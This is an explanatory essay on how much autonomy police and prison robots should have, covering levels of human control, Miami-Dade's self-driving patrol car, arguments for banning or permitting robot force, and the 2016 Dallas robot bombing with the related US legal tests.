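# How Much Autonomy Police and Prison Robots Should Have, and Who Should Decide

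## What police and prison robots do, and what it means to give one autonomy

Police forces use robots to handle bombs, look into rooms where someone may be armed, film the scene of an emergency call and patrol public places. Some prisons have tried the same kinds of machines. A person steers most of them by remote control, but manufacturers also sell models that navigate on their own, and a Florida sheriff's office has begun testing a self-driving patrol car. People disagree about which tasks such machines should have, how much of each task they should do without a person, what they should do when someone gives them an unlawful order, and which elected bodies should set the limits. All of these disputes depend on the meaning of words, especially "robot" and "autonomous", that police, manufacturers and journalists use loosely.

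### What counts as a robot

Lawyers who write about police robots tend to borrow a test from robotics called sense-think-act. A machine passes if it takes in information about its surroundings, processes that information and then acts physically on the world. *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey of the American market and the law around it by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, adopts the test because it is broad enough to cover both ground robots and drones. A drone passes because its cameras and positioning sensors take in the scene, its onboard computer keeps it level in the wind, and its rotors move it. A camera bolted to a lamp post fails, even with sophisticated software, because it cannot move around or touch anything. Crime-forecasting software also fails. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016), an early law-review article on the subject, likewise distinguished robots, which can turn their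 analysis into movement, from such software, which police use as guidance for decisions that people then make.

The test leaves some cases unclear. Isaacs and colleagues quote two scholars who doubt that a good legal definition of "robot" exists, because people, algorithms and ordinary machines overlap too much. Joh's version would include a program that shops online, even though it has no body. Asia Pacific Security Magazine counts acoustic devices that disperse crowds with noise as human-operated police robots, though a loudspeaker that an officer aims by hand senses nothing.

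A machine can be a robot without having any autonomy. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal machine that could not make any decisions of its own, and Joh still calls it a robot.

### Function, autonomy and discretion

A robot's function is the task its owners allow it to do. Isaacs and colleagues sort police functions into first response, enforcing the law, using force, and "proactive" policing, which mostly means patrols that deter crime by being visible. They argue that judging police robots in the abstract makes little sense, because a machine that films a car crash and one that shocks a suspect raise different problems even when the hardware is the same.

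Autonomy is the extent to which a robot carries out a task without a person directing it, and it varies separately from function. A robot searching a building has the same function whether an officer drives it with a joystick or it maps and searches the rooms by itself. Robots with the same navigation software could also have different functions, such as carrying a telephone to a hostage-taker or chasing someone down an alley.

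Discretion differs from autonomy. It is the freedom to choose among lawful courses of action. An officer who finds a car parked too long can write a ticket, leave a warning or, on seeing the driver load a wheelchair, do nothing. A machine that reads number plates and tickets every car that overstays has high autonomy, because no person takes part, but no discretion, because it can respond to an overstay in only one way. The people who wrote the rule exercised the discretion in advance for all drivers.

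Researchers often call robots "autonomous" without saying what they mean. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that used the word or a related one. In 238 of them, no definition was stated or implied. Another 235 stated or implied one, and 178 of those meant that no human operates the robot while it runs. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from how actively the robot itself pursues a goal. A robot that wanders at random needs no operator and pursues nothing, while a swarm of drones can actively pursue a goal with people still closely involved. The distinction matters in policing, where a car can drive round a fixed loop with nobody steering and still do little to pursue a goal.

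### Four levels of control

Robotics researchers place robots on a spectrum according to how much a person does while the robot is running. Isaacs and colleagues apply this spectrum to policing.

Teleoperation, or direct remote control, is at the low end of the range of autonomy. Most bomb-disposal robots and many police drones work this way. In 2026, residents of Murfreesboro, Tennessee, feared that their police department was moving towards autonomous drones. Police chief Michael Bowen replied that an operator in the field flies all the department's drones by hand, according to NewsChannel 5's *Murfreesboro police address concerns over expansion of drone technology*.

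In assisted teleoperation, a person steers the robot and software helps with parts of the job. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot, for example, decides where it goes and what it picks up. The robot may avoid a collision by itself if the operator drives it towards a wall, and it may help to grip a package once the operator has brought the arm close.

Under supervisory control, the robot carries out the task while a person watches and can override it or give it a new objective. The self-driving patrol car in Miami-Dade County, Florida, is an example. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office's *Looking Back, Moving Forward Together* (2025), a staff newsletter, places the car at "Level 3" on the scale engineers use for self-driving vehicles, and says this means the car drives itself while a deputy stays inside as a safety driver. The office mentions Level 4, at which the car would be empty, as a possible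 next step.

Executive control gives a robot the most autonomy. A person sets a general goal, such as "patrol this car park", and the robot pursues it without anyone watching. The K5, a wheeled security robot from the American company Knightscope, can patrol this way.

The same robot can operate at several of these levels. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a robot that an operator drives on some days, that navigates under supervision on others, and that patrols alone on others still. The levels can also differ within one patrol. Joh described a Chinese police robot, AnBot, that patrolled independently but needed a remote operator's command to grab people with its mechanical arm or use its electric-shock device. A rule that assigned the whole machine to one level would misdescribe it, because it had more autonomy in patrolling than in using force.

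### One knife call, four ways

Suppose a caller reports a man with a knife behind a restaurant, and police send a wheeled robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and a shock device. A person or a machine has to choose the route, judge whether the man is a threat, and decide whether to talk to him, keep a distance, wait for officers, leave, or use force.

| Level of control | Who chooses the route | Who judges the threat | Who chooses the response |
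|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator, who steers all the way | The operator, from the video | The operator |
| Assisted teleoperation | The operator; software only avoids obstacles | The operator, from the video | The operator; software may help to carry it out, for instance by keeping the camera on the man |
| Supervisory control | Software, to an address that the operator enters; the operator can reroute it | Software, which flags a knife and estimates the distance; the operator can reject the finding | Software, which begins a response such as stopping and playing a warning; the operator can halt or change it |
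| Executive control | Software | Software | Software, within limits that the department set beforehand |

Both kinds of teleoperation require the operator to initiate every action, so the large change comes with supervisory control, which lets the robot act unless the operator stops it. An operator who glances at another screen while the warning plays leaves the robot unsupervised with the man for those seconds. Joh saw the same difficulty in military plans for one person to oversee dozens of machines that make split-second decisions, since that person would have at most a veto. A department whose policy requires "supervisory control" could therefore end up with something close to executive control if it gave each operator twenty robots to watch.

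Suppose next that the man is a cook on a cigarette break who forgot to put the knife down. An operator would probably notice the apron, speak to him briefly through the loudspeaker and drive the robot away. Software might also detect the apron. It has discretion if its instructions let it choose between warning the man and retreating, but not if they prescribe one response to every visible knife. The robot is equally autonomous under either set of instructions, because no person takes part in the decision.

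A department can use different rows of the table for different parts of a task. It could let the robot drive to the restaurant unwatched, have an operator take over on arrival, and require a sergeant to authorise any use of the shock device. The last requirement is an example of human approval, which means that a named person must authorise a specific act before the robot performs it. Because the rule applies to a specific act, it can be combined with any level of control. Human approval differs from a power to intervene because no shock follows if the sergeant does nothing.

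### What police use in 2026

The most common police robots are still the least autonomous. Joh counted hundreds of robots in American police departments in 2016, most of them for bomb disposal, and Asia Pacific Security Magazine describes most police robots in use as human-operated. But police now use robots for tasks well beyond bomb disposal. Isaacs and colleagues note that in 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used one to take a gun from a barricaded man.

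Police have expanded their use of robots most visibly with drones. In 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from the roof of their headquarters in response to 911 calls. Operators in a control room fly the drones and pass what they see to officers on the way, who can watch the video on their phones. By 2023 the programme had answered more than 16,000 calls. Police call this arrangement "drone as first responder", a term that doesn't specify how much control people have. People control the aircraft in Chula Vista, but software from DJI and DroneDeploy can also fly police drones along preset routes. Spending on police drones continues. *Durham's drone debate* (Davis, 2026) reports that in June 2026 residents, police and council members in Durham, North Carolina, argued for nearly two hours over a $16 million contract with the police supplier Axon that would include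 new drones.

Some of the largest American police forces have adopted four-legged robots, which reporters usually call robot dogs. New York and Los Angeles both chose Spot, made by Boston Dynamics. Legs let the robot cross ground that would stop a wheeled one, but they don't determine how autonomous it is. An officer can steer it or set it to navigate under supervision.

The word "autonomous" fits patrol robots better. When New York's police announced a six-month trial of the K5 for Times Square and its subway station, Route Fifty's *NYPD pilots GPS darts, autonomous patroller and reintroduces robot dog* (2023) described a machine five feet tall and nearly 300 pounds, moving at 3 miles an hour. Without an operator, it can navigate by laser and sonar, detect people in restricted areas, read number plates, and pick up the identifying signals of phones and other devices nearby. The K5 alerts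 someone when it detects a person, but it cannot detain anyone.

Outside the United States, police have tried patrol robots for a wider range of offences. Isaacs and colleagues list a Chinese "road patrol robot" that identifies moving violations and the drivers who commit them, a similar system on trial in Hong Kong, robots that Singapore used against smoking in prohibited places, and robots that Tunisian police used to enforce a pandemic curfew. These reports date from 2019 to 2022. Isaacs and colleagues observe that some of these machines work much like ordinary cameras, only mobile, while others add analysis such as plate recognition. So the autonomous part, where there is one, seems to be moving about and spotting the offence, not deciding whom to punish. Joh reported in 2016 that Dubai planned to have patrol robots with artificial intelligence on its streets by 2020, but that report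 doesn't show that it did so.

### The self-driving patrol car

The gap between how these robots are advertised and how they are used is widest in Miami-Dade. The sheriff's office launched the Police Unmanned Ground vehicle, or PUG, on October 1, 2025. The nonprofit Policing Lab fitted a 2022 Ford Explorer with cameras, plate readers, a drone and self-driving equipment, and gave it to the office at no charge. CBS News' *Miami-Dade authorities debut driverless police car to patrol neighborhoods* reported that residents might soon see a police car with no one behind the wheel. In *When the patrol car drives itself*, police captain Cardona described the nation's first deployment of an autonomous patrol car and a 12-month pilot to measure response times, deterrence, officer safety and public trust. Police Chief Magazine's *AI on Patrol* goes further and describes a hypothetical autonomous police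 vehicle that switches on its lights and sirens when an emergency call comes in.

When Miami-Dade launched its autonomous police car, Cetoute (2025) reported in *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* that a deputy would stay on board for at least the first year and that the car would not join high-speed pursuits. Almost four months later, a spokesperson for the sheriff told WLRN that the car was not yet active in the field and that the pilot had no end date (*Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service*, 2026). Anthony Grubisic of Policing Lab added that an officer would sit behind the wheel during the pilot and that the car "cannot and will not pull over a vehicle or issue tickets."

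No report published since January 2026 appears to show the car on ordinary patrol. The delay follows from Policing Lab's timetable. Its managing partner, Sean Malinowski, said in Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026) that the car would spend six months at community events, then six months to a year on a closed course with a safety driver, and only later patrol without one. If the first stage began at the launch, the closed-course stage would end between October 2026 and April 2027.

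It is also unclear how much the software would decide once the driver is gone. The sheriff's office wrote that the system adjusts patrol routes to crime trends in real time, using a forecasting method called risk terrain modeling. Grubisic said the car would keep to predetermined routes, within speed limits and inside a fixed area, even in the later phase. Perhaps the software will choose among routes that people have approved. It would then be pursuing a goal in Kim and colleagues' sense, by going where it forecasts crime. Otherwise, the software would take over the driving and little else.

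The car may still be worth having for its visible presence. Malinowski expects one car to patrol about 8,000 hours a year, compared with the roughly 300 a department realistically gets from an officer, at about a third of the cost of putting an officer in a vehicle. He also believes a marked car can cut crime by 20 to 30% where it patrols, though this is the developer's expectation and not a finding from the pilot. Jalopnik's *Miami's New Self-Driving Police Car Can't Actually Do Any Policing* replies that a parked police car does the same job, and that other departments would have to pay about $200,000 for this one. They disagree about whether visible presence is worth the money, but neither expects the car to judge a suspect.

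In October 2026, Rico Boyce, the police chief of Raleigh, North Carolina, proposed autonomous patrol vehicles for the city's downtown. They would follow preset routes and stream live video to the department's crime center, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026). Based on that description, Raleigh would automate the driving, and people in the crime center would presumably still watch the video and decide whether to send an officer.

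## The case for barring robots from using force

Most people who want to stop police robots from using force accept robots that defuse bombs or look into rooms. They object to robots hurting, restraining or threatening people. They disagree about how much of this to ban, for how long, and whether a ban should cover robots that an officer steers. A smaller group thinks engineers should not build robots for the police at all.

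### What each proposal would forbid

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants the broadest permanent ban. In *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, its policy analyst Jay Stanley (2022) proposed a law that would bar all police robots, including drones, from carrying anti-personnel weapons or using any force, even a push or a nudge. The ban would apply even when an officer was controlling the robot. Police could keep using ordinary bomb-disposal robots, because they aren't designed to deal with people.

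Human Rights Watch has supported two bans that cover different machines. In 2021, *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* supported a New York City bill to ban armed police robots and any use of a robot that was substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The bill would have applied to remote-controlled robots. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, calls for a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would bind police as well as armies, but it would still allow a police department to own an armed robot that an officer steers.

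Some manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, already forbid customers to arm their robots. Stanley and Human Rights Watch want laws as well, and Stanley notes that Boston Dynamics' competitor Ghost Robotics has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military. The libertarian magazine Reason has argued for a legal ban on machines using force against people, because it expects that police will progress from defusing bombs with robots to restraining suspects with them unless the law stops them.

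*Force* proposes a moratorium instead. It is part of *Police Robots*, a template for laws on ground robots and drones from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. Under the moratorium, police could not equip a robot with a weapon for use against a person, use a robot or anything attached to it in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone, or use a robot to physically threaten anyone. The prohibitions cover both lethal and less-lethal force.

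A separate rule covers physical contact that police don't intend as force. A robot should not deliberately touch a person without consent, push an object against them or block their way. The exceptions are protecting that person during a search and rescue operation and keeping people away from a hazard. In the knife call behind the restaurant, this rule would stop the robot from parking across the alley to hold the man there. The rule is less clear on whether the robot could place itself between him and a waiter, because that depends on whether an armed man counts as a hazard.

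The Policing Project gives two reasons for waiting. American police lack effective oversight and the law often shields them from liability, so robot force is too risky for now. Researchers also know too little about how such robots affect people and their rights. The moratorium could last until a task force that included community advocates had studied the subject. The task force might:

- survey the force-equipped robots on sale or in development, at home and abroad;
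- set criteria for assessing them, such as accuracy and data security;
- find out what the public thinks, especially where police would be most likely to use the robots;
- identify the safeguards and use-of-force standards that should come first;
- study the implications for long-term safety and existential risk;
- propose legal changes, including an end to immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that leads to injury.

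Good results on these points would be a reason to lift the moratorium. The ACLU's ban has no such condition.

### When human-rights rules allow force

Opponents of armed robots often judge them by the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Under these principles, police must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. If force is unavoidable, they must keep it proportionate to the offence and to their legitimate aim, minimise injury, and get medical help to anyone they hurt.

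The threshold for firearms is higher. Police may shoot to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may also shoot to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape. In every case, they may shoot only when less extreme means are insufficient, and may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable" to protect life. They should normally identify themselves, warn the person, and allow time for the person to obey.

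American law is looser than the international rules. The philosopher Peter Asaro compared the two in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), a draft of the argument he published that year as *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* He found that some states had no law on lethal force by police, and that some rules let officers shoot fleeing people who posed no significant risk. He concluded that an engineer who built American standards into a robot would be acting irresponsibly. The problem extends beyond the United States. In his 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called for a concerted effort to bring national laws into line with the international rules.

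The Basic Principles, which are international rules, require a threat of death or grave injury before police use firearms, but lesser force need only be necessary and proportionate. A robot that only held someone's arm would therefore face an easier legal test than one that fired a gun. Asaro sometimes writes as if the firearms threshold applied to all police force.

### Judging necessity and proportion

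Human Rights Watch and Asaro both argue from these rules to a ban on machines that decide for themselves to use force. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Police force is lawful only if it is necessary and proportionate, and a killing that fails this test violates the right to life.
2. To apply the test, someone has to read a person's intentions and weigh one harm against another in a situation that nobody planned for.
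3. Machines cannot do this reliably.
4. Therefore, machines should not decide to use force.

Asaro supports the third premise by arguing that threats are hard to recognise. Almost any object can be a weapon, so software that detects hammers or sticks cannot identify who means to hit someone, and treating everyone on crutches as armed would be absurd. Police have shot people who were holding toy guns, and at least one deaf man who did not follow spoken orders. A robot would have to avoid the same mistakes. Human Rights Watch also suggests that an armed machine might make people show fear or anxiety, which it could then classify as threatening.

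The third premise depends on the state of technology, so it supports a ban only as long as robots have these limits. When Asaro wrote that reading intentions was nearly impossible for foreseeable robots, he offered Apple's Siri as his example of good speech recognition. AI systems now converse far better than Siri could, which also weakens Human Rights Watch's claim in 2025 that there was little prospect of a machine defusing a standoff as a person could. Still, conversational skill doesn't show that a system can judge the intentions of a frightened man in a dark alley.

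Asaro also makes an argument that would still apply if the software improved. A robot's prediction that a suspect will attack is a probability based on people who resemble him, and Asaro thinks that even a very high probability may not justify irreversible harm. He compares this with a traffic camera, which cannot detect that a speeding driver is taking a woman in labour to hospital. The driver can explain later and have the fine cancelled, but a suspect who has been killed cannot appeal. However, police officers also shoot on uncertain predictions, and Asaro admits that it isn't clear how often they are right. His argument is therefore a reason to restrict irreversible force by anyone, and it is a stronger reason to restrict robots only if people understand a suspect's reasons better than robots do.

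Most of this case concerns robots that choose their own targets. Human Rights Watch reports that the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at assemblies. Heyns also had doubts about remote control, remarking in *A drone is not a cop* (University of Pretoria, 2014) that a remotely controlled armed drone could hardly use the minimum force required or assist people who need help. *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (UN Human Rights, 2019) gives a related reason for limiting remote force: distance reduces the chance to assess a situation and resolve it without violence.

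### Human dignity

The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Every person has inherent worth, and respecting that worth when deciding whether to kill requires understanding what a life is and what its loss means. A machine doesn't understand this, so if it decides to kill someone, it treats that person as an object. Human Rights Watch concludes that no machine should make the decision, however low its error rate. Heyns (2017), writing about war, likewise held that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even where other human-rights considerations might seem to favour it.

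One objection is that an officer who shoots in panic or out of prejudice may think no more about the value of the victim's life than a robot would. Human Rights Watch replies that people can uphold the rights of others, often do, and can face the consequences when they don't. This shows that human decisions leave room for respect, but not that a victim is better off being shot by an officer who gave them no thought than by a robot. Someone who cares mainly about how many people die could reasonably give the argument little weight.

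Dignity is a weaker reason to ban robots that an officer controls, because a person still makes the decision, but Heyns thought it mattered there too. In his 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, he described a South African crowd-control drone and argued that using unmanned systems against striking mine workers, even with less-lethal weapons, could easily be seen as treating them as less than human. This is partly a prediction about how people would react, which the Policing Project's task force could test by asking them.

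### Distance, malfunction and hacking

The practical objections apply most directly to remotely controlled robots. An operator sees only what the cameras show and is less aware of the surroundings than an officer at the scene. A poor signal can delay or distort commands, the weapon may misfire, and someone may hack the system and take control of it. Because these failures can kill people, an armed robot's risks may exceed its benefits if the failures are likely enough, even when every officer means well.

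Neither Stanley nor the Policing Project puts a number on the risk. In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, Stanley (2016) supported his warning about hackers with examples from drones, cars and medical devices, but cited no case of a hacked police robot. Engineers can also reduce such risks, for example by making a weapon lock when its signal drops. The argument therefore seems to support a moratorium until technical standards are in place more than a permanent ban.

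Stanley adds that force will become more common if officers can use it without danger to themselves, and the Policing Project reports a related fear that officers will see a suspect on a screen as less human. Evidence about how often police use force could confirm or refute both predictions.

### Weak accountability

Stanley's case for a total ban relies heavily on how rarely American officers are punished. He wrote in 2022 that over 98% of police shootings since 2013 had led to no criminal charge against the officer. Police were killing around a thousand people a year, and Black people were three times more likely than white people to be among them. If officers already escape punishment for unjustified force, and robots make force easier, robots will lead to more unpunished force. However, the 98% figure includes lawful shootings, and Stanley doesn't estimate how many were unlawful, so it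 shows that prosecutions are rare but not that officers usually get away with crimes.

People also disagree about whether remote-controlled robots make accountability worse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an expert's comment that the Dallas bomb raised no special legal problem. The expert reasoned that a human controlled the robot throughout, so liability was the same as if the operator had placed the bomb by hand.

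It is harder to hold someone accountable for the use of force when a robot acts autonomously. Human Rights Watch argues that courts would struggle to convict an operator for something the operator could not predict, and that victims would face legal obstacles in suing the programmers. Asaro suggests that police departments might be liable in lawsuits, which would compensate some victims but would not put any individual on trial. Robots can keep detailed logs of what they did, but Asaro doubts that records are enough, because officers faced no charges for several well-known police killings that were caught on camera.

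### Refusing to work with the police

Tom Williams and Haring, in *No Justice, No Robots*, go further than any ban on weapons. Writing in 2023, the two roboticists argued that people in their field should refuse to collaborate with American police on anything, including bomb-disposal robots. Their argument is about trust:

1. Collaboration makes a researcher vulnerable, so it is justified only if the researcher has good reason to believe that the partner has suitable dispositions.
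2. The partner includes the individual officer, the department and the institution of policing.
3. The history, incentives and conduct of American policing give good reason to distrust the institution.
4. Therefore, no collaboration with American police is justified, however decent the officer or useful the robot.

Williams and Haring give the example of an engineer called Rita. Someone could use a delivery robot she builds for a hospital to push patients downstairs, but she has no reason to suspect that anyone there wants to. If she builds a bomb-disposal robot for a police lieutenant, however, she has to consider that police have already fixed explosives to such robots. Even if nobody misuses hers, her work may make the police seem more respectable and may deter students whose communities police have mistreated from entering robotics.

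They reject the reply that police could reform first. They report that in Los Angeles only 5% of civilian complaints, and none of those alleging discrimination, ended in the civilian's favour. They want other institutions, such as social work, to take over the useful projects, a change that would require deeply cutting or abolishing police forces.

Someone could accept everything they say about police misconduct and still want a robot to approach a bomb instead of a person. Refusal may also achieve less than they hope. They believe roboticists have unusual power because police robots need specialist design. But they also report that the Pentagon had transferred 700 robots to police by 2016, and a university laboratory does not stop those transfers by turning down a police contract.

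### A gunman whom only a robot can reach

Supporters of armed robots usually point to a case like Dallas, where the gunman shot 12 officers and killed five. Suppose such a gunman is still firing at people. He has ignored warnings and negotiators, and he would probably kill any officer who approached him, but a robot could reach him with an explosive. The Basic Principles would let an officer shoot him, because killing him has become strictly unavoidable to protect life. The ACLU's ban and the Policing Project's moratorium would both forbid police from using the robot, and his next victim might die as a result. A treaty against autonomous weapons would allow police to use it, because an officer could steer the robot.

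Stanley's answer to this case changed between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 he accepted that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations where lethal force was justified, but he asked for strong policies to confine it to emergencies. He described Dallas as the tip of a pyramid, above a far larger number of encounters in which police should not use robot force. In 2022 he used the same image to argue for a total ban, and dismissed examples like the gunman as "movie-plot scenarios". The main question is whether an exception for emergencies would stay narrow.

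The record so far supports each view in part. Stanley reported in 2016 that vendors were already citing Dallas to sell robots built to kill. Williams and Haring cite a 2018 case in Maine in which police used a robot to bomb the home of a mentally ill resident, a much less extreme situation than Dallas, where the gunman had just killed five people. But the Policing Project notes that American police have not used lethal force by robot since Dallas, although little in the law prevented them. So Stanley was probably wrong to call overuse inevitable, at least for lethal force.

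Another reply is that a robot able to carry a bomb can usually carry something milder. An article on the politics blog Duck of Minerva makes this point about Dallas, naming tear gas and flashbangs as alternatives, and adds that an operator who is out of danger has no need to shoot first. Welinder, also writing about Dallas, expected that robots might make some threats less immediate and help police make arrests without deadly force. But the ACLU and the Policing Project can't use this reply, because their proposals would keep tear gas off robots too.

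Supporters of a ban can use Asaro's argument that self-defence, the reason for many police shootings, cannot justify force by a robot, because an attack on a robot only damages property. If a gunman can harm only the robot, nobody faces an imminent threat and police can wait. Meanwhile, an unarmed robot could watch him, bring him a telephone or even remove his gun, as one did in Los Angeles County in 2016.

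None of this helps if he is shooting at people who cannot get away. In that case, a supporter of a total ban must accept that some of them may die to prevent robots from using force wrongfully in other cases. The Policing Project's position is easier to defend because it accepts that risk only until the research and legal reforms are finished.

### Whether a ban can stop at lethal weapons

No weapon is reliably non-lethal, which weakens the case for a narrower law aimed at lethal machines, like Atlanta's measure. UN Human Rights avoids the term "non-lethal" for this reason. Whether a weapon kills depends partly on where police use it and on whom. Heyns described how tear gas can build up in a closed space or set off a stampede, and he advised against using a Taser on someone standing on a wall.

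Lawmakers could define the ban by type of weapon, such as guns and explosives, but police could then put shock devices on robots, and some of the people they shocked might die. Lawmakers could instead define it by likely result, as the New York City bill did in part. Suppose a shock device kills one in every thousand people it is used on. A ban on uses substantially likely to kill would allow the device, because no single use meets that standard, but a robot fleet that used it 3,000 times would kill about three people. The Policing Project's wording avoids this gap by including any use reasonably likely to injure.

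Stanley thought in 2016 that the danger of overuse was greater with less-lethal weapons, because police see less at stake and may use them in confusing situations such as riots. Heyns warned that officers might rely on the "less-lethal" label and fail to ask whether they needed so much force. Both points favour including these weapons in a ban. But police would then lose an option that could sometimes replace a gun, and UN Human Rights warns that officers who carry only a baton and a firearm may put themselves and the public at greater risk. It would let states authorise remote-controlled and even autonomous less-lethal weapons, but only if the states can ensure that ordinary use complies with the law, and it wants an appropriate measure of human control over any force.

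A ban on lethal arms can therefore stop police from using a robot to kill someone on purpose. But a city that wants to guarantee that police robots won't kill anyone also has to keep shock devices and tear gas off them.

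## The case for robots that use force only on a human's command

Some police departments oppose a total ban because they want a robot available for the rare emergency when nobody can safely reach an attacker. They would let the robot use force if a senior officer gave the order and a person controlled it. San Francisco's police sought such a policy in 2022. The Policing Project notes that supporters often add that they do not currently plan to use such robots.

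Supporters argue that a remotely controlled robot is legally a tool. Wanebo (2018), in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, described the Dallas robot as an extension of the officer who controlled it. On this view, the choice of weapon makes little legal difference. The legal website FindLaw explains that the US Constitution sets the same test for force used with a gun, a fist or a robot. Even the ACLU accepted in 2016 that lethal remote force can be constitutional.

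### The Dallas killing

On the evening of July 7, 2016, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling and Philando Castile. Just before 9 p.m., as the march was ending, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran named Micah Johnson stepped out of a parked car and started shooting police officers. According to Police1's *Timeline*, he killed five officers and wounded nine others, along with two civilians. The first reports gave a lower toll.

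Police cornered Johnson on the second floor of a community college about 15 minutes after the first shots. He had taken cover behind a brick corner. To reach him, officers would have had to open a door within a few feet of his rifle or walk about 30 feet down a bare hallway. They also had little protection where they were, because his bullets went through the drywall. The two sides exchanged more than 200 rounds.

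Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson for about four hours. Johnson asked how many officers he had killed, said he wanted to kill more, and falsely claimed he had planted bombs. Gordon offered to let him tell his story to television crews, but Johnson refused. The police chief, David Brown, thought Johnson seemed delusional. Gordon disagreed. In *Inside the Dallas ambush*, a Police1 interview ten years later, he recalled that Johnson was lucid and determined and had come to die.

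Meanwhile, the tactical team looked for a way to end the standoff. Thompson (2020), in *Standoff*, describes what they rejected:

- Tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting, and many officers had no gas masks with them.
- Firing heavy rifles through the wall meant guessing where he was, in a building full of police and perhaps students.
- Bringing down the ceiling would have taken an enormous bomb.
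- A robot with a shotgun moved so slowly that he could probably have disabled it first.

Jeremy Borchardt, the team's explosives specialist, suggested using a robot to carry a bomb with a pound of explosive to Johnson. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused, because the team normally used a few grams to open doors. Hertel feared that the blast would injure officers, or that the bomb would fail and Johnson would escape while the officers were pulled back. Borchardt argued that the team already had authority to use deadly force and that nothing required them to use a gun. Hertel then agreed, and the plan went to the chief.

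At about 12:30 a.m. Brown asked for creative ideas. The team presented the robot plan 15 minutes later, and Brown approved it on the way to meet the dead officers' families at a hospital. The machine was an ordinary bomb-disposal robot that cost the department $151,000 in 2008, according to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016).

The Dallas television station WFAA reconstructed the last minutes from interviews and police video. Officers steadied the explosive on the robot with a book from the college library. Police had told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway by remote control, watching through its camera as Johnson crouched with his rifle raised. When it was close enough, he pressed the detonator twice, but nothing happened. As he tried a third time, a colleague pressed a backup detonator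 and the bomb went off, killing Johnson at about 1:30 a.m.

The police called the robot a "last resort" in a statement quoted in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016). Brown told CNN that the choice posed no ethical dilemma and that he would make it again. On January 31, 2018, prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). The grand jury review was routine. The district attorney said that a grand jury had to examine every police shooting, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

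The grand jury's decision left open whether police could have waited, because a grand jury decides whether to bring criminal charges and doesn't publish its reasons. Johnson was surrounded, and officers covered both exits. But Gordon still thinks using the robot was right, because Johnson could have charged at men who had little cover. Outsiders had little chance to judge, because officials refused requests for the autopsies, ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts while the investigation was open. WFAA requested the whole file in October 2018 and got most of the video only in 2021, after a ruling by the state attorney general and a further complaint.

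Police often use robots to carry phones to people who have barricaded themselves in. Anyone who remembers the story about the phone in Dallas may now have a reason to shoot at the robot instead of picking up the phone.

### The "objective reasonableness" test

American courts treat police force as a seizure, which the Fourth Amendment requires to be reasonable. Most of the test for reasonableness comes from two Supreme Court decisions. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned an officer who shot an unarmed 15-year-old in the back of the head as he fled a burglary. The Court held that police may not kill someone to prevent an escape unless the suspect poses a threat of serious physical harm to the officer or to others.

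*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the reasonableness test to all use of force by police. A court considers how serious the offence was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or trying to flee. It judges the force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight, and ignores the actual officer's motives. It also allows for split-second judgments in tense and fast-changing situations. An officer who shoots a man holding a toy gun may therefore have acted lawfully if the mistake was reasonable. Sutton (2026), in *Raising the Standard for Using Force*, quotes an officer who compared the *Graham* decision to part of the profession's DNA.

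Robots weaken the case for that allowance. An operator behind a wall may be under stress, but isn't about to be shot, and can usually take longer to decide. Wanebo therefore proposed a stricter test for any deadly force that police have time to plan, with or without a robot. A court would also ask:

1. How long did the officers have to decide?
2. Were non-lethal alternatives available and practical, and did the officers consider them?
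3. Was the situation static or changing?
4. Did the suspect pose an imminent threat at that moment, or was he only in a position to pose one?

The fourth question is the hardest in the Dallas case. Johnson was armed and had promised to kill again, but he was behind a corner and the robot went to him. Wanebo concluded that the bombing was reckless but still reasonable, and so constitutional. A stricter test might not have changed the result, but it would have required the police to show why they couldn't wait, which the ordinary test addresses less directly.

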